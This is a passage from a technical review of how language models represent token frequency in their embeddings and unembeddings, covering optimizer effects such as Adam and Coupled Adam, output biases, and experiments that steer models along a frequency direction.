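Later work on newer models found a more complicated pattern. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* reconstructed the average hidden state from word frequencies, removed one singular direction of the unembedding matrix from it at a time, and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. (Singular directions are like principal components, except that one doesn't subtract the average vector first.) In small Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, the biggest changes came from removing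 the directions along which the unembeddings vary most and those along which they vary least. Removing these directions changed the logits of infrequent and randomly chosen tokens much less.

The two results can both be right. A correlation over a whole vocabulary counts each of 50,000 tokens equally, so the top 100 barely affect it. A weak component could separate the most common tokens from the others and still be useless for ranking the others by frequency.

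Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested the weakest directions of the unembedding in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state that lies in the weakest 5% of directions with its average over many documents. This moved the logits less than equally long changes in random directions did, but on average it changed the predictions several times as much. This seems to be because probable tokens differ from each other along these directions, while the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along them. The share of the difference between two tokens that lay in these directions was many times larger when the tokens were drawn in proportion to their average probability than when they were drawn uniformly.

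Because Xu kept the average in place, the experiment did not change the overall preference for common tokens. It concerns how a model chooses between "cup" and "glass" in a given sentence. Still, it suggests that a component may be important even if it correlates poorly with frequency.

### Frequency comes first in training

In one test, Cho and colleagues used actual corpus frequencies, estimating how often each token occurs in the Pile from a sample of 14.3 billion tokens. They repeated the regression on Pythia's unembeddings at successive training checkpoints and found that frequency became readable very early in training. In the one-billion-parameter model, this happened before the weights had moved noticeably towards their final values. Larger models reached a slightly better fit at almost the same time. The timing was similar for the replications of GPT-2 in the blog post *GPT2 is unigram-ist*,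 where most of the improvement came in the first 100 steps.

This timing makes sense because a model that hasn't yet learned to use context can do no better than predict the unigram distribution everywhere. Each token then has nearly the same probability in every context, so the log of its average probability nearly equals the average of its log probabilities, and the main approximation in the derivation becomes nearly exact. At that stage the unembeddings have to contain a frequency direction, unless the model can store frequency elsewhere.

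*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models' predictions first approached the unigram distribution, which reflects only word frequency, then the bigram distribution, which also takes the neighbouring word into account, and later moved away from both. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They included transformer, Mamba and RWKV models, which process context in quite different ways. In all of them, the correlation with word frequency peaked early, followed by the correlations with longer and longer word sequences. When the three kinds of model were trained on the same data in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. This fits an explanation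 based on the output layer and the training task, which all three have in common.

The correlation with word frequency later falls, and falls further in larger models, but regressions on finished models show that the frequency direction is still there. A finished model's predictions differ from the unigram distribution in each context, but they still have to average out to roughly that distribution.

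Mature models can also return to frequency-based prediction when context doesn't help. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia-12B on sequences of tokens drawn at random according to their frequency in the Pile. At training step 1,000, the model's loss fell somewhat over the course of a sequence, and after step 8,000 it fell more. Apparently the model had to process some of the sequence before it stopped predicting ordinary English.

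### Storing frequency in a bias

The frequency information could also be outside the unembeddings altogether. Some models add a learned number to each token's logit, the output bias b(w):

logit(w) = u(w) · h(x) + b(w).

Setting b(w) to the log of the token's frequency would give the model the unigram distribution without relying on the unembeddings, which could then be used to represent the effects of context. People who build classifiers often initialise the bias this way.

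Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether BERT and GPT-2 do anything like this. Only BERT has an output bias, but both models have a bias in the final layer normalisation, just before the unembedding. This step rescales the hidden state and then adds the same learned vector in every context, so the vector is a fixed part of the mean hidden state h̄. It has no entries for individual tokens, so it can favour common tokens only through its product with their unembeddings.

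Kobayashi and colleagues deleted this vector and used KL divergence to measure how far the average predictions then were from corpus frequencies. They also calculated the rank correlation between each token's frequency and the vector's product with that token's unembedding.

| Model | Divergence, intact | Divergence without the vector | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
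| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Without the normalisation vector, GPT-2 small's average predictions became much flatter, with too little probability on common words and too much on rare ones. Deleting BERT's output bias, the obvious place to store frequency, raised the divergence only to 0.23. In BERT base, the hidden states were nearly perpendicular to the normalisation vector before the model added it, so most of the preference for common words seems to come from adding this vector.

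The vector also changes with the training text. Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine learning papers. The vector's correlation with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with frequencies in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) found in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that the output bias also went unused in translation models, barely changing during training when it started at zero. One plausible reason is that each training step can make only one small change to a token's bias but can change all of the several hundred numbers in its unembedding at once, so the unembeddings encode log frequency before the bias does.

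Meister and colleagues then set the bias to the log of the unigram distribution before training, and it stayed there. This changed what the rest of the network learned. An ordinary model gives frequent tokens higher probabilities when they are the correct answer, even if the bias is deleted. Deleting the bias reversed this trend in the models that started with log frequencies in it. Translation quality was comparable or better on five of six datasets. A strong frequency direction in the unembeddings therefore seems unnecessary if another component supplies frequency information from the start. A probe on those models' unembeddings would show how much of that direction remains, but Meister and colleagues left the effect on the embedding space to future work.

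GPT-2's two largest versions hardly depend on the normalisation vector, yet their average predictions match the corpus as well as the small version's do, so their attention and feed-forward layers must be adding the shared component to the hidden state. Those layers have to do this in Llama and Qwen models, because the final normalisation rescales without adding a vector and there is no output bias.

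The exact part of the derivation implies that if the mean hidden state were zero, every token would have the same average log probability, −B. Common tokens could then be more probable on average only if their log probabilities varied more across contexts. If log probabilities were normally distributed, then for "the" to be a million times as probable on average as some rare token, the variance of its log probability would have to be larger by about 28. That would be very strange, since "the" is plausible in many contexts.

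### A direction that the softmax all but requires

Any softmax model that has no output bias and whose average predictions are roughly right should therefore have a frequency direction in its unembeddings. Finding one in a new model is a bit like finding an intercept in a regression. It doesn't show that the model has a dedicated feature for how rare a word is, or that any layer uses such a feature.

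Suppose someone shuffled all the tokens in a training corpus, so that context carried no information about what comes next. A model trained on this corpus could do no better than predict the unigram distribution at every position. If it predicted that distribution exactly without an output bias, its unembeddings would have a perfect frequency direction. A probe would then score higher on this model than on GPT-2, even though the model would have learned nothing about language except how common each token is.

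Some findings are not explained by what the softmax requires, such as the frequency information in Pythia's separate embeddings. Another comes from a smaller version of the recurrent network that Wang trained with an output bias. The bias learned to favour common function words, so the state no longer had to, but the mean state became only 6% shorter. Wang suggests that the mean state has some further role, perhaps as a stable reference length for the normalisation step, but did not test how removing it would affect the model's predictions.

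## How training moves the vectors of rare and common tokens

The softmax nearly requires a frequency direction in the unembeddings, but this doesn't explain how training produces one, or why input embeddings that are separate from the unembeddings have one too. Both answers depend on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each number in the model. Training repeatedly moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

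### One step at the output layer

The loss at one position is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In plain gradient descent, a training step changes the unembedding of each token w by

η × (1 − p(w)) × h if w is the correct token, and

−η × p(w) × h if it is any other token.

Here h is the final hidden state, p(w) is the predicted probability of w, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. All the unembeddings therefore move along the same line. The correct token's vector moves in the direction of h, and every other token's vector moves in the opposite direction, in proportion to that token's probability.

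Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01. The table gives the changes in multiples of ηh.

| Token | Probability | Change if "the" is correct | Change if "hedgehog" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| into | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| hedgehog | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.99 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The changes always sum to zero, because the correct token's 1 − p is exactly the probability that the other tokens share.

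Suppose the same hidden state comes up 100 times, and "the" follows 70 times, "into" 29 times and "hedgehog" once. If the model already gives the tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, "hedgehog" moves by −0.01 on 99 steps and by +0.99 on the other, so it ends up where it started. The other two tokens also stay in place on average. If the model instead starts by giving each token a probability of one third, the average change per step is initially +0.37 for "the", −0.04 for "into" and −0.32 for "hedgehog". The three vectors then keep spreading out along h until the differences between their logits match the differences between their log frequencies.

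Early in training, when a real model can hardly use context, the average update to each token's vector depends mostly on how common the token is. This update points along the mean hidden state, which is why the mean hidden state serves as the frequency direction.

### Tokens that are never correct

The vector of a token that never occurs in the training data still moves away from h at every step. Biś and colleagues (2021) based an explanation of anisotropy on this. At each step, the vectors of all tokens except the correct one move in the same direction, which they called the common enemies effect. They expected the effect to be strongest for rare tokens, which are seldom the correct one and so seldom move back towards h.

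BERT can be used to check this because its vocabulary includes 994 unused tokens that were never an input or a target in training. Any change to their vectors at the output layer came from their being wrong answers. Biś and colleagues compared these vectors with those of ordinary tokens, using a token's position in BERT's vocabulary as a rough guide to its frequency. The unused tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with a group of a thousand rare tokens and 0.27 with a group of a thousand very frequent ones. Evidently, the rare tokens were in much the same region as tokens that training had only pushed away.

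This is good evidence about rare tokens, but weaker evidence for a line running from rare to common. Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is, so if all vectors share a large component, they all look similar. Biś and colleagues found that most of the anisotropy in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 came from such a shared component. In the smallest GPT-2, subtracting the average vector raised a measure of evenness from 0.12 to 0.91, where 1 is perfectly even. Tokens of similar frequency still tended to cluster after the subtraction, so the shared component seems to be separate from the arrangement by frequency.

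### Why the average vector moves

This explanation can't account for the shared component. If the changes to the unembeddings sum to zero at every step, their average can't move, however many tokens move away from h. One token's long move in one direction cancels the very short moves of tens of thousands of others in the opposite direction. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) pointed this out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* and showed that the average also stays fixed under gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients.

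Their answer is Adam, the optimizer that developers use for most language models. For each number in the model, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient (the first moment) and one of the squared gradient (the second moment). It then moves the number by

−η × first moment / (√second moment + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. A number whose gradients are usually small gets larger steps than it would under plain gradient descent.

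For unembeddings, small gradients mostly belong to rare tokens. A token's squared gradient is (1 − p)²h² when it is the correct next token and p²h² when it is not, where p is the probability the model gives the token and h is the final hidden state. The first case occurs as often as the token does, and in three small GPT-2-style models the typical (1 − p)² hardly depended on frequency. In the second case, the typical p² was roughly proportional to frequency. Both contributions therefore grow with frequency. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also measured the second moments of the gradients directly, and a linear fit against frequency had an average R² of 0.85.

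Since Adam divides by the square root, a token that is a million times rarer than another has its gradient scaled up a thousand times more. In the three-token example, starting from equal probabilities, the average changes were +0.37, −0.04 and −0.32. Dividing them by the square roots of the frequencies gives +0.44, −0.08 and −3.23. These no longer cancel, and the average vector moves away from h by 0.96 per step. (The example is rough, because the proportionality comes from models that were already partly trained.)

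The effect on a token that never occurs is larger still. Its gradient always pushes its vector away from h, and the gradient's size is proportional to p. Adam divides by the typical size of this gradient, so p largely cancels out. If the pushes have a fairly constant direction, the vector moves away at nearly full speed even when the token's probability is one in a million, until the gradient becomes so small that ε dominates. Under plain gradient descent, the same vector would hardly move. Biś and colleagues were right about the direction of the pushes, but Adam is needed to turn them into a large shift of the whole vocabulary. This fits a 2022 observation by Yu and colleagues, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite, that the gradients of rare tokens cause the anisotropy.

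Their analysis counts only gradients from the output layer, although they trained models with tied weights, where each vector also gets gradients from its use as an input. This simplification seems reasonable, because Lopardo and colleagues tracked both kinds of gradient in a tied version of OLMo-1B over the first 1,000 steps and found that the output gradients dominated early on.

### Training with Coupled Adam

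To test the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk modified Adam so that every token has the same effective learning rate. Their version, Coupled Adam, replaces the second moments of the individual token vectors with their average over the vocabulary. The rest of the network still uses standard Adam.

They trained models in pairs, one with each optimizer. The smaller models had 125, 355 and 760 million parameters and trained on 5, 10 or 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText, with three runs for each combination. The larger ones had 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 26 to 210 billion tokens of another collection, with one run each. In the table, "relative shift" is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. It is 1 if all vectors are identical and 0 if they are centred on the origin. The last two columns show the correlation between a token's unigram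 probability and the length of its vector.

| Model and training tokens | Relative shift, standard | Relative shift, coupled | Length correlation, standard | Length correlation, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 | −0.54 | 0.87 |
| 125 million, 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| 760 million, 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | −0.64 | 0.81 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | −0.52 | 0.71 |
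| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.52 | 0.69 |

With Coupled Adam, the shift almost disappeared in the smaller models and fell by about two thirds in the largest run. The correlation between vector length and token frequency also changed sign in every run, so common tokens had longer vectors than rare ones, the reverse of the result with standard Adam.

The models did not get noticeably worse at predicting text. For the smallest model, trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 3.03 to 2.97. For the 2.6-billion-parameter model, it rose from 2.257 to 2.273 when trained on 52 billion tokens, but fell from 2.131 to 2.129 when trained on 210 billion. Similarities between the vectors also matched human judgements of word similarity much better, with the correlation rising from 0.05 to 0.57 in the smallest model.

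Two further experiments support the explanation. Training the token vectors of the smallest model with momentum instead of Adam gave a relative shift of at most 0.02 and a length correlation of 0.71 to 0.76, much like Coupled Adam, although the loss was somewhat higher. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the shared second moment by factors from 1/32 to 32, the length correlation stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. The sign of the correlation evidently depends on whether rare and common tokens get different effective learning rates, not on how large the learning rate is.

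The reason some shift remains in the larger models is less clear. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspected tied weights but didn't test this. A follow-up paper, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026), trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters with and without tied weights. With standard Adam and a high learning rate, the average unembedding moved far from the origin even when the weights weren't tied. Tying therefore isn't necessary for the ordinary shift, but the experiment didn't use Coupled Adam, so it can't explain the remaining shift.

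### What depends on the optimizer

The shared shift does not affect how well a linear probe can predict frequency, because the regression's constant term absorbs it. It also leaves the softmax output unchanged, because adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all logits at a position by the same amount. Stollenwerk and colleagues subtract the average unembedding after every training step. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the predictions, the loss and the gradients unchanged, but it helps in practice because very large logits cause rounding errors that can ruin a training run.

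The same shift can explain why the length correlation changes sign. Suppose 50,000 tokens follow Zipf's law exactly and are placed on a line by their log frequency, with zero at the average. The most common token lies 9.8 natural-log units above zero and the rarest only 1 unit below, because most tokens are rare and the average is close to them. Common tokens are then furthest from zero and have the longest vectors. Plain gradient descent and Coupled Adam produce roughly this arrangement because they keep the average near the origin.

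If every token moves more than 4.4 units towards the rare end, the rarest token ends up further from zero than the most common one, although the distances between tokens stay the same. This sketch leaves out the thousands of other ways in which real vectors differ, but it shows how the relation between length and frequency can reverse without any change in the readout.

The optimizer determines where the average vector lies and whether rare tokens have long or short unembeddings. The frequency direction should depend much less on the optimizer. Models trained with Coupled Adam reach about the same loss as the others, so the softmax derivation implies that a frequency probe should work on them too.

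Nobody seems to have tested whether the optimizer changes how well a linear probe predicts log frequency from the token vectors. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk don't report a regression of log frequency on the vectors, and they correlate vector length with probability rather than log probability, so their result isn't comparable with a probe's R². The optimizer could well affect R², especially because Adam moves the vectors of the rarest tokens much further than plain gradient descent does. It could also affect how prominent frequency is among the principal components after the mean vector is subtracted. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk released their code, so running the probe on a pair of small models would take fairly little compute.

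### Separate embeddings learn only when the model reads them

When the input and output weights are separate, the input side works differently. A token's input embedding can affect the loss only if the token occurs in the text the model is reading. If the token is missing from the current batch (the texts the model processes in one step), the embedding's gradient is exactly zero, so input embeddings get no steady push away from anything.

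In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) calculated how unevenly training updates the vectors of rare and common tokens. If a token has frequency f and a batch contains N tokens, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to f × N for rare tokens. They took frequencies from a Wikipedia corpus of about 120 million tokens and assumed 200 billion training tokens in batches of 16,384. A token that occurs once in the corpus would get about 1,660 updates, while the most common group would get 1.66 billion, a million times as many.

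The second number is far too high because it applies the approximation for rare tokens to common ones, and so counts occurrences of the token rather than updates to its embedding. At that batch size, 200 billion tokens make 12.2 million steps, and an embedding can get at most one update per step. The ratio is therefore about 7,000 to one, which is still very uneven.

Their analysis also assumes plain gradient descent, although they trained their models with Adam. Under Adam, a rare token still gets few updates, but they are larger. With their settings for the two running averages (0.9 and 0.95), a single appearance after a long absence moves each number in the token's embedding by a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate, spread over the next few dozen steps. This total hardly depends on the size of the gradient, as long as the gradient is well above Adam's ε.

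Measurements of how much vectors move are consistent with this. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* took each token's vectors at successive checkpoints, excluding the start of training, and measured their average distance from their centre. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency, so rarer tokens tended to move more. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. The paper attributes the pattern to frequent tokens settling early because they get so many updates. Adam's large steps for rare tokens or a slow drift in one direction could produce the same pattern.

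Weight decay is one source of such a drift. It shrinks every number in a vector by a small fraction at each step, whether or not there is a gradient. Jaiswal and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 and a maximum learning rate of 0.0001. In the usual version of weight decay, the fraction is the product of these two numbers, or 0.001% per step. At that rate, an embedding with no gradient would lose half its length in about 69,000 steps. Common tokens get gradients often enough to make up for the loss, but rare tokens may not.

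Lopardo and colleagues compared OLMo-1B's separate input embedding and unembedding matrices after 20,000 training steps with their random starting values. The average cosine similarity was 0.87 for the input embeddings and about 0.56 for the unembeddings, so much of a typical input embedding at that stage was still its random starting vector.

### How frequency can still be readable in the inputs

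Probes can read frequency from vectors that training has moved only slightly, provided the movement has the same direction for all tokens. For example, if random vectors have length 1 and 2,048 numbers each, their positions along any fixed direction have a standard deviation of only 0.022. If training adds a shift along one direction that follows log frequency and has a standard deviation of 0.044, a probe will reach an R² of 0.8. The typical vector will become only 0.1% longer, which is too small a change to see in a plot of vector lengths.

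Vector length can also track frequency when no single direction does. If common tokens moved far from the origin equally in all directions while rare tokens shrank towards it, length would follow frequency closely, but a linear probe would find nothing because the common tokens on opposite sides would balance out. For a linear probe to detect frequency, something besides unequal numbers of updates and weight decay must push the embeddings in the same direction, by an amount that depends on frequency.

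In *LLMs universally learn a feature representing token frequency*, the post that reported the 20-model survey, Osier (2024) proposes that models use the feature to store bigram statistics, meaning how often one token directly follows another. The idea builds on an earlier theory that the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices should roughly contain these statistics, because that product determines how the current token affects the next prediction if no layer intervenes. Osier presents this as a hypothesis and notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has shown that models universally store bigram statistics.

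It is not obvious that storing bigrams requires the current token's frequency. For a current token i and a next token j, the ideal logit is

log p(j | i) = log p(j) + log [p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))].

The first term depends only on the next token. To produce it, every embedding needs the same component along the unembeddings' frequency direction, so this component contains no information about which tokens are common. Any information about the frequency of i has to come from the second term, which describes how the tokens that follow i differ from the average.

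This could work through grammar. The token " the" usually precedes nouns and adjectives, most of which are fairly rare, whereas a noun like "chord" often precedes a comma, " of" or " and". If this pattern is general, the embeddings of rare tokens must raise the logits of common tokens more than the embeddings of common tokens do. A probe could then predict the current token's frequency from its embedding, although the embedding would actually encode how common the next token is likely to be. To test this, one could calculate the average log frequency of the tokens that follow each token, then check how well the probe still predicts frequency after controlling for that average.

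The hypothesis is harder to apply to GPT-2 Small, whose weak response to steering was part of Osier's reason for proposing it. The model ties its embedding and unembedding weights, so the dot product of two token vectors is the same in either order. Without other layers, " Los" would raise the logit of " Angeles" exactly as much as " Angeles" would raise that of " Los", so the tied matrix can't store bigrams properly by itself.

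Models may also use the frequency of the token they are processing. Jaiswal and colleagues built a transformer with extra tables of token vectors, and a small linear component in each layer calculates from the hidden state how much of these vectors to add. In the last layer of a version with eight tables, this component gave the option of adding nothing an average weight of 0.53 for the rarest tenth of tokens and 0.89 for the most common tenth. So a linear formula could extract frequency, or something correlated with it, from the hidden state. The extra tables also lowered the loss by 0.70 on the rarest tenth and by only 0.07 on the most common tenth. This would be expected if rare embeddings are poorly trained, though the tables also add a lot of parameters. An ordinary transformer has no such component, so it is unclear whether its layers use the information in a similar way.

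### Whether rare tokens have longer or shorter vectors

Published reports mostly agree on how vector length varies with token frequency when they study the same matrix and training method. Otherwise, they can seem to contradict each other. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* cites two earlier papers for the claim that frequent tokens have shorter vectors, while Jaiswal and colleagues found that they have longer ones.

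| Source | Vectors | Length as tokens become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk | Tied, standard Adam, no weight decay on the token vectors | Mostly shorter |
| Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk | Tied, Coupled Adam, no weight decay on the token vectors | Mostly longer |
| Lopardo and colleagues | OLMo-1B, separate inputs, after 20 billion tokens | Almost constant |
| Lopardo and colleagues | OLMo-1B, separate outputs or tied, early in training | Longer up to about 10,000 occurrences, then shorter |
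| Jaiswal and colleagues | Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, weight decay of 0.1 | Longer |

In unembeddings and tied matrices, rare tokens can have long vectors because the softmax pushes them away at every step and Adam enlarges the pushes. Weight decay does little to stop this. If a number in a vector is 0.02 and the weight decay is 0.1, the decay per step is only 0.002 times the learning rate, while a steady push under Adam can be as large as the learning rate. Stollenwerk and colleagues used a different version of weight decay in their 2026 experiments, and the average unembedding still moved far from the origin at high learning rates.

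Separate input embeddings get no such push, so nothing counteracts the decay when a token is absent. This would explain why Jaiswal and colleagues saw the vectors of rare tokens keep shrinking during training while those of common tokens kept growing. They don't say whether their model's weights are tied, but they argue that a token gets a gradient only when it appears in the batch, which is true only if the weights are separate.

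OLMo-1B's output vectors are harder to explain. They get shorter with frequency among very common tokens, as in the GPT-2-style models, but the rarest tokens have short vectors too. This may be because the vectors were measured early in training, before the pushes had added up. Another possible cause is Adam's constant ε. Adam stops enlarging a token's steps once its gradients are small compared with ε, and the rarest tokens have the smallest gradients. The GPT-2-style models may have had a similar curve, since a single correlation like their −0.5 or −0.65 could hide it.

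None of these experiments varied only weight decay and reported vector length by token frequency for both matrices, so its role is inferred from models that differ in several other ways. A direct test would be to train the same small model twice, with and without weight decay on its token vectors, keeping the embedding and unembedding matrices separate in both runs. If the explanation is right, removing the decay should lengthen the input embeddings of rare tokens much more than their unembeddings.

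## What happens when the frequency direction is pushed or removed

Probes can't show whether the frequency direction affects what a model writes, so researchers have also tried changing its contribution.

### Adding the direction to the final hidden state

Osier multiplied the fitted frequency vector from the 2024 survey by a chosen number and added it to GPT-2 Small's final hidden state, just before the unembedding. In the published example, the model normally chose " Paris" as the next token. Pushing towards rare tokens eventually changed this to " Cologne", and pushing towards common ones changed it to " London" and then to " New".

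These changes required very large multiples of the vector. At the extremes, the model always produced whichever token scored highest or lowest on the direction. Osier reports that unrelated directions usually change the output at much smaller multiples, and concludes that the model is relatively insensitive to this one.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Osier added the vector after the last layer, where only the unembedding remains, and the unembedding is a fixed multiplication. Let g be the vector of probe weights for the natural log of frequency, so that u(w) · g equals ln f(w) plus a constant, apart from fitting errors. Adding k × g to the hidden state then gives

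new logit(w) = old logit(w) + k × ln f(w) + constant.

The softmax ignores the constant, so

new p(w) is proportional to old p(w) × f(w)^k.

Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power k, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At k = −1, a model that had been predicting the unigram distribution would give every token the same probability.

Suppose " Cologne" is 4 times rarer than " Paris" and 6 logits behind it (both numbers are invented). At k = −1, " Cologne" gains only ln 4, or about 1.4 logits, on " Paris", so it needs k = −6/1.39, or about −4.3, to draw level. At that strength, a token 1,000 times rarer than " Cologne" gains about 30 logits on it. Unless that token started at least 30 logits behind " Cologne", its logit is already higher than those of both cities, and the output changes from " Paris" to a very rare token without ever being " Cologne".

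Since " Cologne" did appear in Osier's example, the real gap was probably smaller, or the frequency difference larger. With a gap of 2 logits and a 20-fold frequency difference, k = −0.67 would be enough for " Cologne" to appear, and the much rarer token would gain only 4.6 logits on it.

Large strengths also magnify the probe's errors. If the probe misjudges a token's frequency by a factor of 2.7 (one natural-log unit), the token's logit will be off by 4.3 at k = −4.3. At extreme strengths, the token with the highest logit may therefore be one whose frequency the probe badly misjudges, not the rarest token in the vocabulary.

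The order of the four tokens in Osier's example also follows from the formula. Each token's logit is linear in k, with a slope equal to the token's log frequency. As k rises, only a token with a larger slope can replace the top token, so the top tokens have to appear in order of their scores on the direction. Any other vector would likewise order the top tokens by their scores on that vector. The example confirms that the direction ranks these four tokens plausibly, but it isn't evidence about how GPT-2 uses frequency.

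In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved a similar result for steering in a simplified language model and checked their predictions on eleven real ones. As the steering gets stronger, most tokens' probabilities rise, peak and then fall, and only those of the tokens the vector favours most keep rising. With frequency steering, a token gains probability as long as its log frequency is above the average for the steered prediction. That average rises with k until it exceeds the log frequency of every token except the most common.

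The length of the added vector is also an unfair way to compare directions. The shortest vector that closes a gap between two tokens' logits points along the difference between their unembeddings. If that difference has a length of 4, closing a gap of 6 logits takes a vector of length 1.5 in that direction, but one of length 30 in a direction whose cosine similarity with the difference is 0.05. The vectors of " Paris" and " Cologne" probably differ mostly in which city they represent and only a little in frequency, so the frequency direction is an inefficient way to swap them.

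GPT-2 Small does depend heavily on frequency information at this point in the network, as Kobayashi and colleagues showed by deleting its normalisation vector.

### Editing one token at a time

Cho and colleagues changed the unembeddings of individual tokens and left the hidden state unchanged. To multiply a token's average probability by r, they adjusted its unembedding until their regression of log probability on the unembeddings predicted an increase of ln r. They made most of the adjustment in the dimensions with the steepest regression slopes.

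In the toy vocabulary, the weights for natural-log frequency were (4.6, 1.15). Making "hedgehog" 20 times as likely means raising its logit by ln 20, or 3.0. Moving its vector from (−1, −2) to about (−0.39, −1.85) does this, because 4.6 × 0.61 + 1.15 × 0.15 is 3.0. (With a token that already had a sizeable probability, the softmax would take back part of the increase.)

They picked ten tokens at random and tried to scale each token's probability up and down by factors of up to 20. The error in the table is the absolute difference between the natural logs of the intended and actual factors, so an error of 1.10 means missing the target by a factor of 3.

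| Edit | Error on the Wikipedia text used for fitting | Error on BookCorpus | Typical miss on BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.0 times |
| GPT-2, random slopes | 1.33 | 1.29 | 3.6 times |
| GPT-2, shuffled slopes | 1.18 | 1.18 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-2, fitted slopes | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.2 times |
| GPT-2 XL, fitted slopes | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-J, fitted slopes | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.1 times |

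The edits to GPT-2 and GPT-J were quite accurate, even on books, which were not in the regression data. Edits with random or shuffled slopes did worse than no edit. GPT-2 XL was harder to edit, and Cho and colleagues couldn't explain why. It was also the model in which frequency was least concentrated in a few components.

These results are consistent with Osier's. A 20-fold increase in a token's probability is only 3 logits, and an edit that raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 counts as a complete success, although the token will still hardly ever be the model's first choice. Osier's vector had to raise a token's logit above the highest one, and it also changed the logits of every other token.

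The edit's accuracy still implies that the hidden states share a component that stays fairly stable across contexts. Adding the vector δ to a token's unembedding changes its logit by δ · h(x), where h(x) is the hidden state in context x. Without a stable shared component, this change could vary too much between contexts to produce about the intended factor. Cho and colleagues could estimate the direction for GPT-2 from two text samples of about 134 tokens each. Wang saw similar stability in a single-layer recurrent network, where the running mean of the state had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its final value after ten tokens, and 0.996 after a hundred.

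The edits barely changed the relative probabilities of the other tokens, but most tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary are rare, and even a 20-fold increase in a rare token's probability takes almost none from the rest. Cho and colleagues also argue that, because the edits worked in models with tied weights, the encoding of probability must be orthogonal to the encoding of meaning. The result doesn't establish this, because in a tied model an edited vector changes how the model processes a token only when that token occurs in the text, and most of the edited tokens seldom do.

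### Pushing at a middle layer

In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) added a vector at layer 11 of TinyLlama, a small open model. This is halfway through the network, so the later layers could respond to the change. Andric then measured the average log frequency of the words the model generated and reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

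One steering vector was the average hidden state for the 50 most frequent words minus the average for the 50 least frequent. It shifted the text strongly towards common words (d = 1.67). A second vector, the middle-layer counterpart of Osier's, came from a linear probe for log frequency. It shifted the text slightly towards rarer words (d = −0.30) and made it less fluent. A random direction had no effect.

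The toy vocabulary showed this mismatch mildly, since its probe and its vectors' average shift pointed in different directions. The mismatch doesn't matter at the output layer, where each logit is the dot product of the hidden state and a token's unembedding vector, so the vector used to read frequency from the unembeddings is also the right one to add to the hidden state. At a middle layer, the vector used to read frequency may not be the right one to add.

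A third vector came from recordings of people's brain activity while they listened to stories. It also shifted the text towards common words (d = 0.92), although it was almost perpendicular to the difference vector (cosine similarity 0.01). So at this layer, at least two unrelated directions can make the model use more common words. Andric also used the words' log frequencies to build the third vector, so the label "brain-derived" slightly overstates the role of the recordings. This vector worked in TinyLlama but had no measurable effect in GPT-2. Andric tried the difference vector only in TinyLlama, so its effect in GPT-2 is unclear.

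It is also unclear whether the later layers were responding to frequency itself. The 50 most frequent words in almost any text are mostly function words, so the difference vector may just have made the model use more function words.

### Deleting dimensions of the unembedding

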